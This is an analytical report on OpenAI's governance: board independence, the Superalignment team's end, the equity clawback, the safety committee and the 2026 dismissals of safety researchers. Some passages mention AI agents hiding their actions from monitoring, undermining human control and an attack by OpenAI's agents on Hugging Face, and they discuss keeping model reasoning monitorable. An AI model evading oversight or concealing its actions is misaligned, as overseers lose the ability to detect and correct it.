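Taylor's independence from Altman is ambiguous. TechCentral's *This is the new OpenAI board* (2023) reported that OpenAI announced his appointment and Altman's return together, as parts of one agreement. Altman's side and the old directors both had to accept Taylor, so he was not simply Altman's choice, but he probably would not have become chairman if Altman had objected.

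OpenAI announced the appointments of Desmond-Hellmann and Seligman together with Altman's return to the board, so he presumably had no vote on them. The other six directors joined while he was a voting member. OpenAI has not disclosed whether he suggested any of them or voted on their appointments.

Directors can also depend on a chief executive for work after they leave the board. Simo oversaw Altman as a director and later took a job under him, although nothing public suggests that the prospect of that job affected her conduct on the board.

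### How the count changes with the definition

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the nonprofit's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market: Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Altman, who has invested in several companies that do business with OpenAI. Without Altman, the figure is five of nine. Christiano, who has no known business tie to OpenAI, joined after the count, which made it six of eleven.

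Kolter might qualify as a seventh, since the group's definition includes directors with interests in the AI sector. He co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI safety and security company, and still advises it. But the figure treats Taylor's dependence on OpenAI's models the same as a bank's software purchases, so it is a poor measure of how strong the ties are.

The table shows how many directors would pass each test, using the group's count and the boards' membership in December 2026.

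| Test | Company's board (9 directors) | Nonprofit's board (11 directors) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not work for OpenAI | 8 | 10 |
| Has no known tie to OpenAI or its market | 3 | 5 |
| Has no known tie, if the two banks' purchases do not count | 5 | 7 |
| Voted to fire Altman, or joined while he was off the board | 4 | 4 |
| Has no known tie and joined while Altman was off the board | 2 | 2 |

The agreement requires a majority of the company's nine directors, at least five, to be independent. OpenAI easily meets this requirement if only employment matters, and fails it if every tie on the group's list is disqualifying. If the banks' purchases are too small to sway Vélez and Vince, exactly five directors qualify: those two, Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman. OpenAI's compliance may therefore depend on its own board's judgement about two customer relationships whose size the company has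 not published.

The last two rows are cruder measures of independence. A director who joined while Altman had a vote may owe him nothing. Nakasone, the retired general, for example, had little need of Altman's patronage. Altman may also have preferred a director who joined without his vote. The rows are therefore a better indication of how little outsiders know about the appointments than of how many directors are loyal to him.

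### One person with two duties

Business ties affect only some directors, but all nine who sit on both boards must serve the mission on one and, except in decisions about safety and security, weigh stockholders' returns on the other.

Suppose the company has a new model ready for business customers, and management expects a three-month delay to cost $1 billion. Some safety staff accept the evidence and argument that the model is safe enough to release. Others think the monitoring would miss an AI agent that was hiding its actions. A director who sits on both the nonprofit's board and the company's has to decide whether to support the release.

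Suppose delaying a model's release would cost OpenAI's stockholders $1 billion. As a member of the nonprofit's board, a director asks whether releasing the model now would serve OpenAI's mission. The director should disregard the $1 billion, including the nonprofit's own share of perhaps $250 million, because the nonprofit is a stockholder too and the agreement bars directors from considering stockholders' financial interests in decisions about safety.

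On the company's board, the same director could ordinarily give the $1 billion considerable weight. But this dispute is about safety, so the director must again ignore the money and consider only the mission. In the clearest cases, then, both duties require a director to ask the same question, so one who follows the rules has no conflict.

Decisions that nobody labels as safety decisions can make it harder for a director to judge safety later. The director may approve the launch date, the sales forecast and the monitoring budget as ordinary business, properly considering stockholders' returns. By the time staff disagree about the safety case months later, customers are waiting and the company has spent the money. The director must then set aside a forecast that he or she helped to approve, and perhaps admit that the monitoring budget was too small. Not For Private Gain doubts that "even the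 most informed and conscientious directors" could consistently keep the roles apart.

If the company's board gets such a decision wrong, the nonprofit's board can replace that board's members, but the directors who sit on both boards would be voting on themselves. The group concludes that if these directors are loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's power to hire and fire is "effectively meaningless". The Safety and Security Committee can still halt the release itself.

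OpenAI must also give directors who sit on both boards annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it. The training may help directors notice when they have changed roles, but it cannot give them a reason to prefer one role to the other. It is also odd for an officer of the company to teach them when to put the nonprofit first. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the nonprofit's board has its own lawyer, because having one would probably help more than the training.

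When the restructuring closed, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's later testimony about two requested delays is such evidence, so Weissman's statement is now too strong. But the requests came from a committee whose chair does not sit on the company's board, which supports the critics' belief that separate directors matter.

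### The two directors who serve only the nonprofit

Kolter was the only such director until 9 September 2026, when Christiano joined him. As chair of the Safety and Security Committee, Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives the information the company regularly gives its directors, and anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. The agreement guarantees these rights only to the committee's chair, so OpenAI apparently made Christiano an observer by choice.

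Christiano explained his decision to join in more detail than any other director has. He expects that AI may soon automate AI research, perhaps within several months or only after several years, and that capabilities could then improve extremely fast. He also worries that developers, by training AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, could motivate the agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done. He puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and describes these numbers as subjective beliefs.

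He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion", which might include slowing down development. He also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leaders take the problem. His opinion of his new colleagues is favourable, but he formed it before serving with them.

Reports differ about Christiano's job in the US government. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026) that he heads the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation's announcement lists him as senior technical adviser there. The announcement is the better source because it quotes Christiano, who would presumably have corrected his own title, but it is OpenAI's account, not the government's.

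Whether Christiano heads the centre or advises it matters because its head would have authority over tests of OpenAI's models, whereas an adviser can step aside more easily. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he will recuse himself in his government role from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal keeps him from judging OpenAI for the government while he helps to govern it. It does not limit what he may do on OpenAI's board, and the government loses his expertise on evaluations.

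OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and it appointed Christiano seven weeks before the deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says the condition requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's version requires one "current" nonprofit director besides the chair. "Current" could mean that someone already on the nonprofit's board in 2025 should have left the company's board, but even the critical *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment met the requirement.

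Because Christiano was a newcomer, the number of people on both boards stayed at nine. Moving an existing director instead would have reduced it. OpenAI had also added two directors to both boards in July, so the share of directors who serve only the nonprofit rose only slightly, from one in eight in June to two in eleven in September.

The OpenAI Foundation explained Christiano's appointment by calling him "an independent voice" and saying its governance is stronger with people who will challenge prevailing assumptions. The *OpenAI Report Card* suggests the appointment may have been a publicity move, because it came only seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Both explanations could be true, since a company that needs to fill a seat by October and repair its reputation has good reason to pick someone whom safety researchers respect.

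Christiano's qualifications count in OpenAI's favour, whatever its motive for appointing him. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain said that appointing a new director with expertise in safety would be evidence that the nonprofit takes its responsibilities seriously, and he fits that description well. His appointment has also had a drawback for OpenAI. In November 2026, the California Attorney General quoted, without naming him, his warning about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the state's lawsuit against the company and the nonprofit.

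Christiano will have one of eleven votes on the nonprofit's board, so his influence will depend mostly on the Safety and Security Committee. He and Kolter are the only directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board, so every other member of the committee must sit on the company's board as well. OpenAI has not published the 2024 document that defines the committee's authority, so outsiders do not know whether Christiano and Kolter could halt a release if the other members disagreed.

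## How the board responded to safety departures and the equity clawback

Part-time directors have few ways to learn what management would rather keep quiet, and one of the best is hearing from employees who quit and explain why. OpenAI's directors got plenty of such news in May 2024, six months after Altman's return, when the two leaders of the company's most ambitious safety team left and the press exposed the equity clawback. The board then created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed addressed a complaint to that committee.

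### The end of the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a research team called Superalignment to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, led it with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, is OpenAI's main expense.

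Sutskever voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman was reinstated, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). He had no access to the team's research but formally stayed at OpenAI until mid-May 2024, when he announced his departure in friendly terms. Leike left the same week. His last day was 16 May, according to the Milwaukee Independent, and he gave his reasons on X the next day.

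Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He wanted OpenAI to do more to prepare for the next generation of models. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people.

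About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share through the company's quarterly budget, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Five of Kahn's sources said the problem worsened after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

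Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends partly on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, the team might have expected 20 units every year, five a year for four years, or one or two a year at first and most of the 20 in the fourth year. According to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1–2%. If that figure uses the same base, it fits the third interpretation. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, before it could receive the rest. OpenAI could still have kept its promise by giving the compute to other people doing the same research, but it does not seem to have shown that it did.

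An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that the best explanation was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and gave a different explanation, writing that OpenAI would emphasise rigorous testing of the models it was building more than theoretical work on how to make future models safe. Researchers can reasonably disagree about which approach is better, so the change does not prove that OpenAI was indifferent to the risk. But it does not explain why OpenAI made a public promise and then turned down requests for less than it had promised.

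The directors had good reason to ask whether management intended to keep this promise, because it was public and concerned the nonprofit's mission. They did not have to take Leike's side, since allocating chips is normally management's job and a board that reopened every budget dispute would be running the company. There seems to be no public record that they asked about the promise, or that Leike took his complaint to them before he resigned.

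Sutskever's removal from the board in November 2023 probably made it harder for directors to hear about the problem. He had been the only director with first-hand knowledge of the team's work, which gave the board a source of information that did not depend on Altman. Kahn's sources said he was also the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and the team lost that advocate when he stopped coming to work.

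### How the clawback worked

Leike's first public message had been "I resigned", and many of his former colleagues said nothing. On 17 May, Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, attributed their silence to a contract that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the contract existed.

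The threat behind the contract concerned equity, meaning ownership units in the company, which often made up most of an employee's pay. Equity "vests" on a schedule, and employees generally regard vested equity as theirs, like salary that has already reached their bank account. Vox, where Piper worked, published a second article on 22 May based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Together the two articles describe the following process:

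1. A departing employee received a letter requiring a signed "release of claims", in which the employee gives up the right to sue, within 60 days. Anyone who did not sign would lose his or her vested equity.
2. The exit documents included the lifelong ban on criticism. All the employee got in return was permission to keep equity that he or she had already earned.
3. An employee who signed but later broke the agreement could also lose the equity, which might be worth millions of dollars.
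4. In two cases that Vox reviewed, OpenAI allowed seven days to sign. When employees asked for another week or two to find a lawyer, company representatives resisted, and warned one of them that not signing "could impact your equity".
5. When one former employee hired a lawyer and still refused, OpenAI changed the threat. He would be barred from future tender offers, the occasional sales that let people turn a private company's shares into cash.

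The last step matters because Altman defended the company by saying it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may be true, but someone shut out of every tender offer might be unable to sell their shares for years. Asked about this tactic, OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". That answer left open whether their ability to sell depended on what they had signed.

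Confidentiality agreements are common in the technology industry, but threatening employees' vested equity is not. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat "egregious and unusual". Most departing employees signed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, refused and said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum.

The terms also limited what outsiders could learn from people who had left. In June 2024 Kokotajlo helped organise a group of whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of racing recklessly towards advanced AI. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that their only specific complaint concerned a Microsoft test of GPT-4, and that agreements they had signed might have prevented them from saying more. A director relying on the public debate would have faced the same limits. It is unclear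 whether a former employee could have criticised management privately to a director without breaking the agreement.

### Whose signatures were on the documents

On 18 May, Altman responded to Piper's first article by writing that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and called this one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. He said he "did not know this was happening" and should have known.

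The documents that Vox published four days later made this harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, had signed the letter requiring departing employees to sign or lose their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the confidentiality agreement. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents of the holding company that managed employees' equity, providing all three signatures on the page.

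Those founding documents gave OpenAI the powers the exit letters relied on. Former employees who did not sign a release within 60 days would lose their vested equity. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's holding to zero "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company" and decide who took part in tender offers.

Altman's signatures show that he approved the powers, but not that he had read the clauses or knew how staff were using them. Chief executives sign many long documents drafted by lawyers. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019, that "the team" had noticed it about a month earlier, and that the delay was his fault. When Vox asked how the clauses could have entered the 2023 documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI apologised for the distress but did not directly answer.

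Todor Markov, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, gave a harsher account in a court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit. He said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew and how far he was involved, according to Fortune (2025). Markov had moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, which is a reason for some caution, but a court declaration is a more serious step than a social media post.

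OpenAI withdrew the terms in stages. After Piper's first article, a spokesperson said the company had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if departing employees refused to sign the exit papers. People close to OpenAI told Piper that this was a change of policy, but the spokesperson said only that the statement "reflects reality". On 22 May OpenAI announced that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the promise was mutual. It said it would notify former employees. Vox welcomed this as a huge step forward but noted that OpenAI had not promised to keep tender offers open to people who refused to sign or who criticised the company.

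### What the directors did about the clawback

Altman, Kwon and company spokespeople made the known announcements about the clawback. There seems to be no public record of a board inquiry, a penalty for any executive, or a finding about what Altman knew. Directors may have privately demanded the withdrawal, which would fit the much firmer promise on 22 May. But Vox's sources described a "firestorm" among employees, and the new documents had just embarrassed several executives, so management had enough reason to back down without board pressure.

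The board had reason to open an inquiry whether or not Altman was telling the truth. If he had known about the terms, he had misled employees about them, and the previous board had given a lack of candour as its reason for firing him. If he had not known, his senior staff had been threatening people's savings under powers created by documents he had signed, and the board needed to find out how that could happen. A short review by outside lawyers could have established whether he knew. The board had just used a law firm, WilmerHale, to examine the events of November 2023.

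WilmerHale could not have settled the question of the clawback, because it finished its investigation in March 2024, two months before the clawback became public. Yet Taylor and Summers relied on that investigation when they defended Altman's candour at the end of May, about a week after Vox published the documents with his signature. They may have questioned him about the clawback and accepted his explanation, but if so, the public has not seen what they asked or what he answered.

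The clawback also reflects badly on the previous board. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo were all directors when Altman signed the holding company's documents in April 2023, and D'Angelo had been on the board since before the exit terms began in 2019. Either nobody told them about the terms or they did not object strongly enough to end them. The first seems more likely, because the directors who fired Altman were plainly willing to oppose him. The clawback is therefore better evidence that OpenAI's boards lacked information than that the new directors were unusually deferential. The new directors can still be faulted for how little they visibly did once they had the information.

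### The first version of the safety committee

The board's most visible action was forming the SSC on 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts. Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five employees also joined: Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee could make recommendations to the full board, but OpenAI did not say that the committee could decide matters on its own.

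*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) presented the committee as a new team that Altman would lead "with the same charge" as the one he had dismantled. This was unfair, because Taylor was the chair and the committee's job was to review OpenAI's safeguards, whereas Superalignment had done research. That difference also meant the committee could not make up for the loss of Superalignment.

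Morris was right to see a problem in the membership. Six of the nine original members, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. The committee's first task was to evaluate the company's safety processes, and several of its members ran those processes. It made sense to consult them, because they knew far more about safety than the outside directors did, but as members they were also judging their own work, alongside the chief executive they ultimately answered to. OpenAI said the committee would also consult outside experts, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

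More safety researchers left while the committee was working. By late August, Fortune (2024) had named eight people who had left, several of them known for alignment research. One was John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined the committee as head of alignment science. He left less than three months after joining it, around the time its review was due to end.

### The relaunch without Altman

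The committee had 90 days for its review, which took it to 26 August. The full board then considered the results, and on 16 September OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that it was adopting recommendations in five areas:

- **Governance.** The SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee".
- **Security.** OpenAI would restrict more information internally and hire more staff for its round-the-clock security teams.
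- **Transparency.** It would look for more ways to explain its safety work.
- **Outside collaboration.** It would seek more independent testing of its systems.
- **Launch criteria.** It would build a single safety and security framework that defined when a model was ready to launch, subject to the SSC's approval.

The changes to governance and launch criteria mattered most for oversight because they affected who decides. Much of the rest described work already under way. Under transparency, for example, OpenAI mentioned safety reports it had "long published" with its models, and under outside collaboration it cited existing agreements with the American and British AI safety institutes.

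Zico Kolter, who had joined the board the month before, became the committee's chair. The other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone. Altman, Taylor and all the employees were no longer on the committee. Morris (2024) was headlined *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, but OpenAI's announcement did not mention his exit. Readers could discover it only by comparing the new list of members with the one from May.

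The new committee had more authority and fewer ties to management. It could, "along with the full board", delay a model's release until safety concerns were addressed. That wording left it unclear whether the committee could act if the full board, on which Altman still had a vote, disagreed. The conditions that California and Delaware negotiated in 2025 made the committee's power to halt releases more secure.

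The committee still got most of its information from the people it was supposed to check. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it would have "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams. That engagement could be valuable if staff were free to contradict their managers in front of directors. OpenAI did not say who would choose the representatives or whether they could meet the committee without an executive in the room.

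### A correction or a response to criticism

One interpretation of these events is that the board corrected the company's course. Within two weeks of Leike's complaint the directors had set up a committee, and within four months they had removed the chief executive from it and given it authority over launches. Executives do not usually volunteer for that kind of supervision. Another interpretation is that OpenAI needed to respond to bad publicity and did so without changing management's decisions.

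Comparing the complaints with the changes helps to separate the two.

| Complaint in 2024 | Position by the end of September 2024 | Who announced the change |
|---|---|---|
| Exit terms threatened vested equity | Withdrawn, though tender offers remained a concern | Executives and spokespeople |
| Superalignment did not get its promised compute | No known change | Nobody |
| OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team | Not restored; its research moved to other teams | No change to announce |
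| Altman sat on the committee overseeing safety | He had left it | OpenAI, after a review by the board |
| The committee could only make recommendations | It could help delay a release | OpenAI, after a review by the board |

The board's known changes all concerned the committee it had created in May. Management corrected the exit terms, and nobody is known to have revisited the compute promise or the decision to disband the team. None of the five areas of recommendations that OpenAI published covers compute for safety research, exit agreements or protection for employees who raise concerns, though these issues had caused the trouble. The committee may have made other recommendations privately, since OpenAI had said it would publish an update only "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security".

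The relaunch is therefore best seen as the board correcting its own mistake. In May it had put the chief executive on a committee meant to oversee his company, and in September it took him off. The directors deserve credit for this, because a board that cared only about appearances could have left the committee alone. But the change is much weaker evidence that they were willing to correct management.

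Nobody outside OpenAI knows who wanted Altman to leave the committee. Kolter may have made it a condition of becoming chair, the directors may have accepted the critics' argument, or Altman may have offered to go because his membership had become a liability. The announcement fits all three explanations, which have different implications for the board's independence. Whatever the motive, the change to the committee mattered, because a body created partly for publicity can still use its powers.

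### Safety staff kept leaving

Safety teams continued to close and senior staff continued to leave after the relaunch, which suggests that it may not have addressed the causes of the 2024 departures. OpenAI closed another team, AGI Readiness, when its leader Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024, according to The Next Web. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor, after 16 months. Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) that the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had both left by mid-August 2026.

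These departures are only a rough guide to how well the board was doing. People leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, other senior executives left OpenAI in the same period, and a company can reorganise its safety research without doing less of it. It would be more informative to know whether the SSC interviewed the people who left, since they could give it information independent of management. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether the committee does this.

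David Robinson's resignation is harder to dismiss as ordinary turnover. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he was there for the SSC's entire existence. OpenAI had cited reports like these in September 2024 as evidence of its openness.

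In an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, Robinson wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next. He objected mainly to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that he cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face as an example. He thought AI developers needed the rigour of a nuclear power plant.

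OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. This does not quite address Robinson's argument. He had not denied that OpenAI improves its safeguards after things go wrong, but he thought that this would stop being good enough. OpenAI could reasonably answer that nobody can foresee every failure in a laboratory, and that small early failures teach developers how to prevent larger ones. The strength of that answer depends on whether the failures stay small.

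Robinson told NPR that the "culture is broken", according to Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. His criticism is awkward for the board because the 2024 reforms were mostly procedural, and he was not asking for another committee or procedure. A committee that can delay a launch has some influence over a culture of rushing, since managers who expect a delay may prepare more carefully, but it cannot easily change what the company rewards between launches. That is more a matter for the full board, which can replace the chief executive.

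### The researchers dismissed in October 2026

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. No report has linked their dismissal to Robinson's resignation.

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published their answer, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, as an open letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group (the staff body that assesses models' risks) and the Mission Advisory Council. They said they were writing to them because the groups "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". Of the three groups, only the SSC was known to be a committee of the nonprofit's board.

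Each of them gave a different account of what had happened:

- **Korbak** had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job and that he had tried to follow policies that were still being written.
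- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, but it failed to do so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice dangerous intentions. He said he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed.

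They also denied leaking information for an article in The Information about a less monitorable technique in OpenAI's Astra model. They wrote that the leak had undermined their own work.

OpenAI responded publicly the next day, saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the conduct a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI also denied that the firings had anything to do with "safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni had claimed that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

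OpenAI did not publish the specific violations. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. A company may have good reasons to keep personnel details private, including fairness to the people it dismissed. But these three had already described the allegations themselves, so their privacy is a weaker reason than usual here.

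The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because someone can break a written policy while doing assigned work in good faith, particularly during an emergency. The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, whereas the researchers wrote that they had followed the norms "as they then stood" and that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time". The messages in question and dated copies of the policies, which OpenAI has but outsiders do not, would probably settle much of this.

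The letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, using a term Wang had coined. This supports OpenAI a little, because far more than three people would have been at risk if the company dismissed everyone who spoke up about safety. But the researchers' warning was narrower. They feared that employees would stop working closely with outside safety groups because nobody knew what was allowed. A handful of dismissals could be enough to cause that.

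The 2024 reforms may have made the letter possible. Under the old exit terms, former employees would have risked their vested equity by writing it. It is not public whether the three signed anything when they left, but they criticised OpenAI in detail within about a week.

### Whether the committee answered

The SSC does not seem to have replied publicly. The known answers came from the company, through its press account and statements to journalists, as they had during the clawback affair. The committee may have replied privately or asked to see the investigation's findings.

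Its silence is weaker evidence of passivity than it might seem. The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and tell employees clearly how they may work with outside organisations. It did not ask OpenAI to reinstate the researchers or the committee to review their dismissal. Directors also have good reason not to discuss a personnel dispute in public, particularly one that might end in court.

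The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when OpenAI included METR among its embedded assessors. This met part of the researchers' first request. Nothing published shows whether the SSC had any part in this.

The committee still had strong reason to look into the dismissals. Two of the three had worked on the investigation of OpenAI's most serious known safety incident, and one of them, Korbak, says the company dismissed him over his contact with the independent investigator, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Even if management acted properly, other employees might conclude that being frank with an outside evaluator is risky. The committee relies on outside evaluators and frank employees to learn what management has missed or left out. An inquiry would have protected these sources, and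 it would also have helped management if the dismissals were justified.

The letter says that Balesni discussed his work with "board members and the C-suite" (the company's top executives) and believed that senior people supported it. If the letter is accurate, some directors knew about his work before OpenAI dismissed him and could easily say whether they had encouraged it. None appears to have done so publicly. The letter also mentions a rumour that a board-level memo had been shared, an allegation that the researchers say nobody ever put to them.

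## Who set the terms of the restructuring

The board's known changes in 2024 mostly concerned a committee it had created itself. In the restructuring, the directors faced the larger question of whether the nonprofit should control the business at all. OpenAI planned in December 2024 to end that control, announced in May 2025 that it would keep it, and completed the restructuring that October. The directors approved the final terms. By then Delaware's attorney general had spent a year reviewing the plan, in coordination with California's, and either could have sued to stop it.

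### The plan to give up control

Under the structure OpenAI had used since 2019, the nonprofit managed the for-profit business, and any profit above the caps on investors' returns belonged to the nonprofit. According to *The OpenAI Governance Transition*, this arrangement was somewhat arcane and seemed to make investors nervous. Part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in April 2025 depended on OpenAI completing some kind of restructuring. Management therefore had a strong reason to want a structure closer to an ordinary company's.

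Under the plan that OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", and the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain concluded that the nonprofit would have had only the powers of a minority shareholder. The attorneys general would also have lost nearly all their oversight of the business, because they supervise charities and a charity would no longer have controlled it.

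There seems to be no public record of a director opposing this plan, although it would have removed the board's main power over management. A conscientious director could have supported it. Advanced AI is extremely expensive to develop, and a rich charity might do more good than one that controls a company too short of money to matter. But that argument depends on how much the nonprofit would receive for giving up control. In January 2025, its stake would reportedly have been worth about $30 billion, while OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $340 billion.

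Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who has legal authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI intended to convert. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal, according to the Delaware Department of Justice. The review was already under way when OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

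### Musk's bid

In February 2025 Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and ran the rival developer xAI, tried to buy control of OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* describes an unsolicited offer of $97 billion. The board rejected it that month. According to DW, Taylor later testified that it was a formal takeover offer from a consortium led by xAI.

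The board's refusal to sell OpenAI to a competitor is weak evidence about its independence, because management also opposed the sale. A director devoted to Altman had at least as good a reason to refuse as one devoted to the mission.

The bid made the planned price harder to defend. Under the December plan, the nonprofit would have given up control and its claim on future profits for a stake reportedly worth $30 billion. Directors who had just refused $97 billion would have struggled to explain why less than a third of that was fair. The comparison is rough, since a hostile bidder may name a high price mainly to cause trouble.

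It also gave OpenAI a defensive reason to leave the nonprofit in charge, because nonprofit control can protect a chief executive as well as restrain him. On 17 February the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering new powers for the nonprofit's board to fend off a hostile takeover, and noted that companies often use such powers to entrench their founders. Not For Private Gain connects that report to the powers the nonprofit now has over the company's board. It argues that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the company, those powers would mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

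### The reversal of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The company would still remove the caps on investors' profits, so investors kept the part of the plan that most directly affected their returns.

A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations had wanted more than this. On 9 April they had petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect the charitable nature of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, though the company had abandoned the most disputed part of its plan ten days before sending the letter.

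OpenAI credits the reversal partly to its board's deliberation. The Delaware Department of Justice says it came after "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI and the department each have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI has acknowledged talking to both attorneys general's offices before it decided, so their accounts differ only on how much the talks mattered.

The May announcement did not define "control". Jennings spent the following months in what she called a "long and intensive negotiation". California and OpenAI signed their agreement on 27 October, and the restructuring closed the next day.

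### What the two states required

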